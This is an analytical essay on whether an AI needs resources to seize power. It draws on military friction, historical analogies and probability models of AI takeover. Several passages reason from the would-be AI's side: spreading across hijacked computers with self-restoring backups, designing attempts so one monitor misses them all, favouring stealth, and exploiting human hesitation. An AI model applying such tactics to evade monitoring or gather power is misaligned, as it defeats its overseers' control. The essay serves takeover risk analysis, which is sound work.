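# Does an AI need power to gain power? How the bootstrapping objection to AI takeover depends on takeoff speed

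## Background: friction, spare resources and takeoff speed

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system, or a group of them, wins control of the world against the wishes of the people living in it. Writers who worry about takeover usually picture a system far more intelligent than any human. The bootstrapping objection is a doubt about whether intelligence would be enough. Real plans go wrong for dull reasons, and powerful actors survive this because they hold more than they need. An AI at the start of a bid for power holds little, and its attempts to get more can go wrong too. (The name is only a label; people tend to make the argument without giving it one.)

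The objection's account of how plans fail comes from military theory. Its strength may depend on takeoff speed, AI researchers' term for how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

### Friction and fog

Friction, in the military sense, is the accidents, delays and errors that make simple plans hard to carry out. The term comes from Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian officer who fought in the wars against Napoleon. In *On War*, he uses it for what separates real war from war on paper. He compares a general to a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey by evening. The traveller finds no fresh horses at the next station, then meets hills, bad roads and darkness, and is glad to arrive at all. Such ordinary mishaps multiply in an army because a battalion consists of hundreds of men, any one of whom can delay the rest. Rain can turn a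 three-hour march into an eight-hour one, and cavalry can get stuck in the mud.

In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, Watts (2004) traces the term "friction" to a letter Clausewitz wrote in September 1806, complaining that the Prussian army had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff. The French destroyed that army within weeks. Watts, a retired US Air Force officer, identifies eight sources of friction in *On War*: danger, physical exertion, uncertain information, resistance within one's own forces, chance, physical and political limits on the use of force, the unpredictability of the enemy, and a poor fit between ends and means.

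Uncertain information is now called the fog of war. Kiesling (2001) points out that Clausewitz never used the phrase and gave fog little weight in his argument. He did hold that commanders have to plan in a kind of twilight, which makes things look bigger and stranger than they are. Distinguishing fog from friction is useful because better information reduces fog but does not fix problems such as a broken axle.

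The 1991 Gulf War shows how much friction a modern army can run into while winning. A US-led coalition with satellites, laser-guided bombs and F-117 stealth aircraft overwhelmed Iraq in 43 days. Yet Watts recounts that low cloud over Baghdad spoiled more than half of the F-117 strikes planned for the second and third nights. On the third day, some bombers turned back because they could not find their refuelling tankers. The coalition's head air planner came to see the weather as his "number-one problem". By the fourth day of the ground offensive, the theatre commander had lost track of his own leading units, and part of the Republican Guard, the Iraqi force he most wanted to destroy, got away.

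In the 1990s some American officers expected sensors and networks to let a commander see everything on a battlefield. Watts thinks the causes of friction are too fundamental for such technology to remove. People under stress can take in only so much information. The information that matters is scattered across units, places and people, and nobody can gather it all in time. Combat is also nonlinear, so a small error in a commander's understanding of the situation can lead to a large difference in outcome. More information does not automatically help. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages before Pearl Harbor, but the attack still took the United States by surprise. New technology mostly changes the form that friction takes. A digital network, for instance, gives an enemy new ways to plant false information.

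*Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (Hughes, 2020) extends the argument to AI. Hughes, an Air Force pilot, expects battlefield AI to thicken the fog of war because it will create new ways to deceive and make decisions too fast for people to check. He cites a RAND wargame in which machines tended to treat a human player's conciliatory withdrawal as a tactical opening. His description of AI as a pattern-matcher with little grasp of what people intend is now badly out of date, but his points about deception and speed have held up better.

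Watts's argument applies only partly to a conflict in which an AI does the planning. Fear and exhaustion would not affect the AI's side, and Watts links friction to the presence of humans in the fighting. But chance, scattered information and an opponent with a will of its own would still cause friction, whoever does the planning.

In Watts's account, the difference in friction between the two sides decides the outcome. He suggests gauging it roughly by how fast each side makes decisions and how many workable options it has left. In May 1940 the German army outpaced French and British commanders so badly that it was like a chess player making two moves for each of the opponent's. An AI might well have an advantage in speed from the start, but workable options are harder to get. Watts remarks that even perfect information is useless to a side with no real alternative to defeat, and keeping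 alternatives open usually means giving something up.

### Slack, or how to win without predicting well

Slack means resources beyond what a plan needs if all goes well, kept to absorb failures. An army's reserve is a familiar example. Clausewitz wrote that a commander must hold back more forces when the situation is more uncertain. A slack-rich strategy goes further by relying on reserves, backups and several parallel attempts instead of precise prediction.

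Spare resources can make up for a lack of foresight. Suppose a garrison needs one convoy of food a week for ten weeks, and storms, breakdowns and ambushes stop one convoy in five. A commander with only enough trucks for one convoy a week has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of supplying the garrison every week. A richer commander sends three convoys a week by different roads and needs only one to arrive. The chance that all three fail in a given week is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the chance of supplying the garrison for all ten weeks is 0.992¹⁰, or about 92%. To do as well with one convoy a week, the poorer commander would have to cut the failure rate from one in five to one in 125, which means foreseeing nearly every storm and ambush, while the richer commander needs no extra knowledge of the weather or the enemy.

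The arithmetic assumes that the convoys fail independently. If there is also a 2% chance each week of something stopping all three at once, such as a spy learning the whole schedule, the 92% falls to about 75%. A fourth or fifth convoy would not reduce that risk, and might raise it, since more trucks are easier to notice. Spare resources also have to be within reach when they are needed. Clausewitz thought it absurd to keep a reserve for use after the decisive battle. His example was Prussia in 1806, which left 20,000 men too far from the river Saale to reach the fighting in time.

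The Gulf War fits the pattern. Coalition crews flew more than 68,000 sorties in armed fighters and bombers, against fewer than 1,000 by the Iraqis, so if cloud prevented a night's bombing, they could try again. The coalition fell short of some of its aims but won by a huge margin.

Iraq's nuclear programme also had plenty of slack. After Israeli jets destroyed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq gave up on plutonium and pursued enriched uranium by three methods in parallel. It dispersed and hid the sites, and used front companies and decoys to mislead outsiders. By the final days of the war, Watts reports, the coalition had identified fewer than half of the sites. Its bombing halted the work but did not eliminate the programme. A much weaker party can therefore run backups in secret, at least for a while, though Iraq had a state's money and territory and most of a decade to prepare.

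### Decisive strategic advantage and takeoff speed

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's essay *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published on Planned Obsolescence, describes it as the ability to impose one's will on everyone else. An actor with that advantage can withstand many setbacks, such as failed convoys. The dispute is over how an AI could gain it while still vulnerable to such setbacks.

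Takeoff speed usually refers to the time between artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all of it. In a fast takeoff this takes days to months, which is too short for society to adapt. In a slow takeoff it takes years, and weaker AI transforms the economy first. Many writers use "hard" and "soft" for roughly the same distinction.

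According to AI Impacts' summary, Bostrom called a takeoff "slow" if it lasted decades or centuries, "moderate" if it lasted months or years, and "fast" if it lasted minutes to days. Most of what people now call slow takeoff would be moderate by his definitions.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed a test based on economic output. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. A slow takeoff in this sense therefore includes several years of unprecedented global growth, during which AI is already very powerful but not yet far beyond human abilities. In a fast takeoff, that stage is missing or too brief to show up. The test concerns the order of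 these events, not when they will happen.

"Slow" is an awkward word for a world in which AI has large effects well before superintelligence arrives. A later essay, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, says the word has made people misunderstand each other for years and recommends "soft" or "smooth" instead. Even the slow takeoff Cotra describes is quick. On the fast view, AI that automates AI research becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, while physical technology barely changes. It then takes months, weeks or even days to produce inventions that would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, the cycle of AI improving AI cannot run at full strength until machines also do the physical work, such as making the chips. People would see the physical world change sooner, but the whole transition would still take only years.

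The best-known proponents of fast takeoff are Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The economist Robin Hanson argued for gradual change in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later became the main defender of that view. Christiano nonetheless put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

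Christiano reasons that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version that already changes the world almost as much. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed this argument in writing. Yudkowsky accepted that there would be precursors but denied that they would need to matter much. He observed that chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have come nowhere near reaching the Moon. He also expected institutions to hold weaker AI back, as when a vaccine takes a day to design and bureaucracy causes the rest of the delay. His main forecast was that the economy would keep growing at about 5% a year until the world abruptly ended.

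An AI trying to take power would have very different resources in these two scenarios. In Yudkowsky's, the world still looks ordinary, and the system may control little beyond the computers it runs on. In Christiano's, AI systems have already spent years doing much of the economy's work, and people have given them machines, money and access because it was profitable. The poorer commander in the supply example had to get every convoy through, but a commander whose customers keep supplying more trucks would not. Does the bootstrapping objection fail if AI gains its resources slowly, through ordinary business?

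## The objection stated: resources are needed to gain resources

Five lines are enough to state the bootstrapping objection, and the fifth follows from the other four.

1. Taking over the world requires many actions in the real world, and friction will make some of them fail.
2. A plan needs slack to survive those failures.
3. Slack consists of surplus resources.
4. An AI has no surplus when it begins its bid for power.
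5. So the AI must take its early steps, including the ones meant to win it resources, without slack.

The objection is that starting without resources makes takeover less likely, not impossible. People with no savings start companies, and a few of those companies become enormous. But an AI without spare resources has to get its first steps right, when it is least able to recover from a mistake.

Premises 1 and 3 are hard to dispute. Premise 2 is weaker, because foresight can replace slack. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence could predict nearly every mishap will reject the objection at this premise. Watts doubts that such prediction is possible because information is scattered and small errors grow. These reasons apply to a machine as well as to a general, but they do not set a limit on how far a much better planner could cut its failure rate.

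Sotos (2021) observes in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* that a superintelligence with no connection to the outside world poses no threat, which is the extreme case of premise 4. An AI with some connections but little else is a harder case.

### Kruel's version

Alexander Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu on the internet forum LessWrong, made this argument there in 2011 and 2012. He was arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design again and again until it far surpasses people. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011), Kruel argued that an AI would need more hardware to do this. Unless it had advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble products molecule by molecule, it would have to get the hardware from the existing economy, for instance by buying shares in chipmakers and having them produce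 more. It would have to do this with its original intelligence, since the improvements would come only after the hardware. It also could not simply trick people into building it a factory, because they would ask questions and it would not yet be clever enough to run a worldwide conspiracy.

Kruel (2012), in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, returned to the point while arguing against donations to the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He listed premises that he thought would all have to hold for an AI to improve itself explosively. One of them, P3.b, is that the AI can create or acquire resources, powerful technologies or the support of a civilisation. Kruel doubted this because making mobile phone chips already takes factories that cost billions of dollars, so the AI would need either a whole technological civilisation behind it or nanotechnology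 already in its control.

Kruel did not think money would solve the problem, because turning money into a working company with real employees takes practical knowledge, feedback and, above all, time. He did not believe an AI could build a new Intel or Apple in a few years without its creators noticing. In the comments he summarized the argument by saying that the AI "can't acquire the resources that are necessary to acquire resources".

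Kruel's case combines a claim about speed with a claim about secrecy. He defended the claim about secrecy by arguing that an AI able to improve itself must be able to predict what its improved versions will do, and that its creators could use the same methods to predict the AI. A commenter replied that programmers cannot predict the next move of their own chess programs, and that people hold contests in writing malicious code that looks innocent. The commenter's argument was stronger. Kruel pictured an AI whose goals its makers could inspect, but developers now train AI models instead of writing them line by line, and they cannot simply read a model's intentions off its parameters. Kruel's claim about speed has held up better, because a chip factory takes years to build and people can see the construction whether or not they know what the AI intends.

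Kruel agreed completely that an AI that already had advanced nanotechnology could take over the world, but he questioned how an AI would acquire that technology.

### A hundred experts in ancient Rome

To illustrate the problem, Kruel imagined sending 100 world-renowned scientists and military strategists back in time to destroy the Roman Empire. The experts represent the AI's initial resources, their knowledge represents what the AI could work out by thinking, and Rome represents present-day society. Kruel thought the experts would fail even if each had a machine gun, because the Romans would adapt and the ammunition would run out. The experts would know how to make more guns but would lack the industry to do so.

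One commenter answered that an AI running on fast hardware might get thousands of years of subjective thinking time before people had discussed the danger. Others replied that the bottleneck was a century of physical work by other people, which thinking would do little to shorten. Their reply seems right for factories and mines, but it is less convincing for steps that are mostly thinking, such as finding a software flaw.

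The next day Yvain (2012), in *How would you take over Rome?*, pointed out two problems with the analogy. Modern experts are hardly more intelligent than Romans, whereas the AI would be more intelligent than its opponents. Modern society also gives a clever attacker far more to work with, including computers to hack. Yvain still thought Rome might give an upper bound on the difficulty of a takeover, and invited readers to plan one by a single time traveller who arrives in AD 1 with no citizenship but all the knowledge of 2012.

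Premise 4 was a problem for many of the plans. One reader proposed buying a plantation in Spain, getting rich with penicillin and better ploughs, and then equipping an army. Other readers asked where the money for the plantation would come from, what would stop a rival from bribing the guards, and why the provincial governor would ignore a secret metal workshop. A printing press would need paper, customers and capital. Several people concluded that the first power base was the hard part, and one said that until you had it you would be "just a sitting duck". Another recalled a Roman story about a craftsman who showed the emperor Tiberius a glass vase that dented instead of breaking. Tiberius asked whether anyone else knew the secret, and had the man killed when he heard that nobody did.

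The more promising plans had the traveller use Romans' spare resources. He might cure an aristocrat's favourite slave and win a patron, or make a fortune in trade, get himself adopted by a leading family and rise through public office. A rich patron can pay for a failed experiment that would ruin a stranger. These plans are speculative, and some depend on knowing the future, which no AI would. But they expose a weakness in premise 4, which is easiest to defend if it counts only what the newcomer owns, when what others will lend also matters.

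### 530 Spaniards

Another reply to Kruel read in full, "Imagine a group of 530 Spaniards". It refers to Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men and brought down the Aztec Empire by August 1521. Kruel answered that the Spaniards had needed help from the Tlaxcalans, a neighbouring people hostile to the Aztecs, and that defeating the other peoples of the region took more than a century. The commenter later called the line a cheap shot and suggested that one Spaniard with smallpox would be a better comparison, since an AI does not have to play fair.

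Kokotajlo made a more careful argument in a short 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, responding to people who thought that an AI starting in a laboratory with little money would need godlike technology to overpower the rest of the world. The conquistadors had no such technology. Their guns took two minutes to reload, and many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo describes conquest as mainly a diplomatic process in which a newcomer wins a small fight, gains allies and uses them in the next one. By his figure, native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army.

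Cortés met as much friction as Clausewitz would have predicted. In April 1520, about 900 Spaniards sent by the governor of Cuba landed to take control of his expedition. In late May Cortés beat them with 266 Spaniards and 200 local warriors, then added most of the defeated men to his own force. About five weeks later the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan. That night he lost between 800 and 1,200 Spaniards, more than he had landed with, and around 4,000 Tlaxcalans. Yet in 1521 he besieged the city with about a thousand Spaniards and at least 50,000 allies, after smallpox had swept through the population.

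Cortés began with almost no resources to spare and had plenty within about a year, because other people had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. This is a counterexample to the idea that a small force can never bootstrap. The Aztecs knew about him almost from the start, and their ruler, Moctezuma, let him into the capital. Cortés could bootstrap in the open because the people who could have destroyed him early on did not. The objection would be much weaker against an AI that could count on the same hesitation.

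Luck played a part too. When someone asked about conquistadors who had failed, Kokotajlo recalled perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and died. He said that Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Incas, very nearly met the same end. When an expedition failed, Spain could send another. AI could likewise get repeated chances if many separate systems make bids for power over the years and only one has to succeed, unless the first failed bid leads people to restrict all the others.

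### A few hundred computers

In another LessWrong thread, a commenter attacked premise 4 more directly, arguing that an AI could probably take over a few hundred computers easily, and that these would be enough to run on while it took over more. People could not shut it down without severely disrupting the internet, because they would not know which machines it was using. Simple backup programs could reassemble it after a shutdown. If hacking proved difficult, earning money to buy computing power would work as well or better.

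The reply has force because software is easy to copy. An AI running on a hundred machines in different countries might survive the loss of ninety-nine, whereas Cortés had no copy of himself to carry on if he was killed. The AI may therefore need few resources to have slack against one kind of failure, its own destruction.

But an AI could survive without gaining power. A second commenter doubted that 100 scattered machines would provide even ten times the useful computing power of one, since they would spend so much effort exchanging data. Attacking many computers is also conspicuous, and defenders set up decoy machines to catch it. The same commenter was willing to bet that within ten years most systems would be safe from remote attacks that need no mistake by a user. The commenter would have lost that bet, but large-scale attacks are still conspicuous, because every additional machine the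 AI breaks into is another chance for someone to notice.

Kruel gave the same answer about money here as in his post, and it is only partly right. An AI can rent servers without founding a new Intel, so if its plan requires only computing power, it can buy more within minutes. Kruel's point about time still applies to plans that require factories, soldiers or laboratories.

### Ten steps, with and without backups

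An invented example shows how much difference exposure makes. Suppose a bid for power takes ten steps and each attempt at a step has an 80% chance of working. The plan has an 11% chance of success with one attempt per step, as with the ten weekly convoys, and a 92% chance with three independent attempts per step.

A failed convoy loses some food and trucks. An AI's attempt might also reveal what it is trying to do. Suppose that every attempt, successful or not, carries a 5% chance of exposure, and that exposure ends the bid. With one attempt per step, the chance of completing a step unexposed is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and the chance of completing all ten is 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%. An AI that launches three attempts at once makes thirty in all. Its chance of avoiding exposure every time is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, which lowers its overall chance of success from 92% to about 20%.

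| Chance that an attempt exposes the bid | One attempt per step | Three attempts at once | Up to three attempts, one after another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 11% | 92% | 92% |
| 5% | 6% | 20% | 49% |
| 10% | 4% | 4% | 26% |

At about 10% exposure, launching backups alongside the main attempt stops helping. (The break-even point is *q* = 10.2%, where 0.8(1 − *q*) equals 0.992(1 − *q*)³.) Above that, an AI with plenty of resources would do worse by launching backups than by making a single attempt.

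The last column is for an AI that waits to see whether an attempt has failed before it makes another. It does much better, because it risks another attempt only if the last one failed. But waiting takes time, and it works only if the AI can still try again after a failure, which it may not be able to do if the failed attempt was detected.

Like the convoy figures, these figures assume independent failures. If a quarter of the failures instead have a shared cause, such as a software update that fixes the same vulnerability on every machine, each attempt still works 80% of the time, but there is a 5% chance at each step that the shared cause makes all three fail. Without any exposure risk, the overall chance of success then drops from 92% to about 58%. If the three attempts always succeed or fail together, the backups don't help and the chance returns to 11%. With the 5% exposure risk included,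 it falls to about 2%, which is worse than the 6% for an AI that makes no backups.

Correlation in exposure has the opposite effect. If one monitoring system watches all three attempts and either catches them all or misses them all, the AI's risk of exposure at each step falls from about 14% to 5%. Its chance of success then rises from 20% to about 55%. An AI would therefore want backups that fail for different reasons but are monitored by the same people.

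The choice of ten steps is arbitrary, but it affects the result, as a commenter on Kruel's post showed. Two premises at 99% each give 98%. Splitting each premise into three parts, and allowing no part more than 99%, lowers the total to at most 94%, although nothing about the world has changed. (Kruel admitted he was wrong to double-count his premises.) Similarly, a plan described as five steps at 80% succeeds 33% of the time, but describing it as ten steps at 80% cuts that to 11%. The table is therefore useful only for comparing strategies, not for forecasting whether a takeover would succeed. The 80% is also a guess. An AI skilled enough to succeed at each step 98% of the time would complete all ten 82% of the time with no backups, provided nobody caught it.

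The objection therefore requires two conditions to be true at once. The AI must start with few resources, since otherwise it could set up backups from its first step. Exposure must also be dangerous, since otherwise an AI with very little could fail, wait and try again until something worked, as a bankrupt founder can start another company. Kruel assumed both conditions. Cortés met only the first, because he had few resources but the people who saw him coming let him live.

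## Which part of takeoff speed matters

The bootstrapping objection assumes that an AI starts with little power and that people can stop it in time. A fast takeoff could make the first assumption more plausible and the second less so. If AI becomes superhuman within weeks, it may bid for power while it still controls very little, but people would also have less time to catch it. Which effect is larger depends on which part of takeoff is fast.

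### Four separate variables

People use "fast" and "slow" for a mixture of four things:

- how quickly the AI's ability grows, meaning how well it can plan, persuade, write software or design machines
- how quickly the resources it controls grow
- how much it controls at the start
- how quickly people can notice a bid for power and stop it

An agent's resources can grow quickly while its ability stays about the same. Cortés was about as able in 1521 as in 1519, but his forces had grown enormously. In Kruel's argument, however, the AI's ability cannot explode until it has more hardware.

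The usual definitions of takeoff also measure different variables. Bostrom's measures ability. Christiano's uses world output, which is closer to resources, although people would still own most of what the AI systems produced. A model that became superhuman over a weekend in a sealed test environment would have an extremely fast takeoff by Bostrom's definition, but would control only some processors. A mediocre model that a government put in charge of its payment system would gain extensive access in a day without becoming more capable.

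The speed of the human response varies just as much. A bank can freeze an account in minutes, but a new law takes years. People can also prepare their response in advance. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in the one Pachocki had suggested. Such limits would slow the growth of AI ability and give people longer to react, but they would not change what an AI already controls.

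### A race between growth and discovery

A simple model shows how the variables interact. Suppose an AI controls resources R₀ when it begins its bid and needs R∗ to win. Its resources grow at a steady rate g, so after time t it has R₀e^(gt), and it reaches R∗ at time T = ln(R∗/R₀)/g. Until then it faces a constant hazard h, which is the rate at which people discover such bids and end them for good. Its chance of lasting until time T is e^(−hT). Substituting for T gives

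chance of arriving = (R₀/R∗)^(h/g)

So the result depends on the size of the gap and on the ratio of h to g. The ratio determines the chance that people stop the AI while it doubles its resources once, which is 1 − 2^(−h/g), or about 7% when h/g is 0.1 and about 29% when h/g is 0.5. The size of the gap determines how many doublings the AI needs, which is about 20 to grow a millionfold and a little over three to grow tenfold.

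| Growth needed | h/g = 0.1 (7% risk per doubling) | h/g = 0.5 (29% risk per doubling) | h/g = 1 (50% risk per doubling) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 79% | 32% | 10% |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 times | 25% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

A large enough head start can matter more than a fivefold difference in speed. An AI that starts with a millionth of what it needs still has a 25% chance of succeeding if h/g is 0.1, but only a 0.1% chance if h/g is 0.5. An AI that starts with a tenth of what it needs has a 32% chance even when h/g is 0.5, which is better than the first AI's chance when h/g is 0.1.

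Faster growth helps the AI because it leaves less time for something to go wrong. Suppose people have a 10% chance each year of stopping the AI. If its resources double every year, it needs 20 years to grow a millionfold and has a 12% chance of getting there. If they double every month, it needs 20 months and has an 84% chance. Fast growth in resources therefore greatly weakens the bootstrapping objection.

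Ability does not appear in the formula, so it matters only if it changes one of the other quantities. An AI that becomes ten times better at mathematics but cannot turn this into money, machines or access has the same chance as before. A cleverer AI might find better investments (raising g), hide its activities better (lowering h), or invent a weapon that needs less equipment (lowering R∗). People who expect a superintelligence to win from a laboratory mostly have the last of these in mind. At h/g = 0.5, an invention that made R∗ a thousand times smaller would raise the 0.1% chance to 3%. Cutting h/g to 0.1 instead would raise it to 25%. In this example, the AI would gain more from stealth or a faster-growing business than from the invention, though a still better invention could reverse that.

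Overseers can also get faster at catching an AI, perhaps by using AI monitors. If the AI's resources grow twice as quickly and the overseers catch it twice as quickly, its chance of success does not change.

### Where the simple model goes wrong

The constant hazard is the least realistic part of the model. It suits dangers that depend on elapsed time, such as a yearly audit or a company's plan to replace the AI with a newer one. Other dangers depend on what the AI does, as in the ten-step example, where every attempt risked exposure. Growing faster reduces only the risk that comes from waiting. Suppose each doubling requires one theft, and people detect 7% of thefts. An AI that grows faster must then steal more often, so its chance of growing a millionfold stays at about 25% at any speed.

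The hazard may also change as the AI grows. The bootstrapping objection suggests that it should fall, since an AI with more slack can survive more failures. Suppose h/g starts at 0.5 and then falls in inverse proportion to the AI's resources. The AI faces a 22% risk of failure in the first doubling, 12% in the second and 6% in the third. Its overall chance of success is e^(−0.5), or 61%, almost regardless of how far it has to grow. With a constant hazard, its chance of growing a millionfold was 0.1%. This is a problem for the objection, because if only the early steps are dangerous, they have to be extremely dangerous to make takeover unlikely. For the overall chance to be 1%, the AI would have to fail during the first doubling about 90% of the time.

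On the other hand, a large operation is easier to notice than a small one. Suppose the AI runs only a 0.1% risk in its first doubling, but the risk per doubling rises in proportion to its resources. It then has a 37% chance of growing a thousandfold and essentially no chance of growing a millionfold. Nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth. It probably depends on the kind of resource, since stolen computing time might attract little attention until someone sees the bill, while an army is easy to notice from the start.

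Two other simplifications overstate the AI's chances. The model holds R∗, the amount of resources the AI needs, fixed, but in a slow takeoff everyone else gets richer too. If the AI's resources double every year and R∗ doubles every four years, the gap closes only three quarters as fast. With a 10% hazard per year, the AI's chance of closing a millionfold gap drops from 12% to 6%. The model also treats resources as a single quantity that grows smoothly, whereas real growth would come in jumps and setbacks. If a plan needs several kinds of resource, it can't go ahead until the AI has obtained the slowest one.

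When reading a forecast of a fast takeoff, one can use the model to ask whether the forecaster expects the AI's resources to grow quickly, or only its ability. The model is no use for estimating the probability of takeover, because nobody has good values for h, g or R∗.

### Ability can grow while the hardware stays the same

The most detailed model of a fast takeoff that uses no extra hardware comes from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which the research organisation Forethought published. They start from the moment when AI can fully automate AI research. To make this concrete, they suppose that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher at an AI company, each as capable as the person and thinking 30 times as fast. That multiplies the amount of thinking by 900. The company's computing power then stays fixed, and only its software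 improves. (Software here includes algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model.)

Software research in the model has two inputs, thinking and experiments. Experiments need computing power, which is fixed, so the experiment input cannot grow. Thinking can grow, because better software gives the company more or better AI researchers on the same machines. Those researchers improve the software again, and so on.

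The loop could speed up or slow down. With computing power fixed, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα − β), where S is the current level of software. Here α is how much research output depends on thinking as opposed to experiments, λ accounts for researchers getting in one another's way when many work in parallel, and β is how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Each doubling of software takes less time than the one before if λα is larger than β, and more time if it is smaller. Davidson and Houlden summarize this as r = λα/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1.

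They acknowledge that their estimates for the model are partly guesswork. Their median for r is 1.2, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. They also estimate that the initial jump in research labour makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. At 8 times the recent pace, software that used to take three months to double in efficiency would take about 11 days. The company has 900 times as much thinking going on, but most of the extra labour is lost to crowding and to the shortage of computing power for experiments, so physical resources limit the gains from greater intelligence even inside a data centre.

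Finally, they assume that software can improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten before it reaches some fundamental limit, and that progress slows on the way there. They ran the model many times with different values and got these results:

| Progress at the recent overall pace | Chance it takes a year or less | Chance it takes four months or less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
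| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

"Overall pace" includes past gains from extra hardware. In the model, half of recent progress comes from hardware, so the AI researchers have to make six years' worth of software progress to get three years of overall progress from software alone.

Davidson and Houlden illustrate the scale with an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. With a millionfold gain in effective computing power, the company might go from 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times as fast. Effective computing power counts better software as if it were extra hardware, and a millionfold gain would be six years of overall progress at recent rates.

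All of these systems would still run on the original chips. The company's money, buildings and machines, and the permissions it gives its AI, could all be unchanged, so R₀ could be the same at the end of the explosion as at the beginning. The additional copies are a kind of resource, because they can do a vast amount of work, but they still need somebody or something outside the data centre to act on their plans. The explosion would make the objection fail only if the new abilities lowered the hazard, lowered R∗ or made outside resources much easier to get. That could happen, since 30 million superintelligent researchers might find a shortcut that nobody has thought of. The model does not cover this possibility, so it cannot be used to estimate the probability.

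The scenario also assumes that people never pause the process to understand what the AI has done or to check that it is safe. It leaves out new hardware too, which would make progress faster.

### How much depends on computing power?

Recent evidence suggests that software contributes more than the half that Davidson and Houlden assume. According to Kaplan, algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. Outsiders had usually overestimated the number of operations.

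The same report includes a comparison, from Kaplan's essay, of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. The three models had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, but their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. The gain came from the later stages, in which a model learns by practising tasks. Those stages also use computing power, but the gain did not require a better base model.

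If software accounts for more than half of recent progress, a software explosion would be bigger than Davidson and Houlden's figures suggest. If it accounts for three quarters, for instance, AI researchers would need four years' worth of software progress, instead of six, to match three years of overall progress. That would make it easier for ability to grow faster than resources.

But Kaplan still thinks computing power is perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two claims are compatible, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take a lot of computing power. An AI company's own research system would already have that computing power, but an AI trying to improve itself secretly would have to get it.

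### What forecasters expected in late 2026

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave the talk on the conquistadors. Its published forecasts have changed a lot in a year. They use a series of milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. A Superhuman AI Researcher makes even the best human researchers unnecessary. After that comes AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual work, and then superintelligence.

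In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that going from Automated Coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. The model's own figures were 26% and 43%. Lifland raised the second figure so much largely because the model left out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which he thought could matter even within a year. So even a group known for expecting fast takeoff relied on growth in physical resources for many of its quicker scenarios.

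The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. The main reason was that AI had become able to do long programming tasks sooner than they expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, changed their dates only slightly. But the AI Futures Project now accounted for the time it takes to train a new model before better software brings any benefit, so it considered very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also suspected that real research has bottlenecks that an idealized model leaves out, so he made a quarter of his simulated takeoffs last at least six months.

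The largest change came in November, because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's progress, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was about twice as fast as in the past, and that most of the acceleration was due to AI. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

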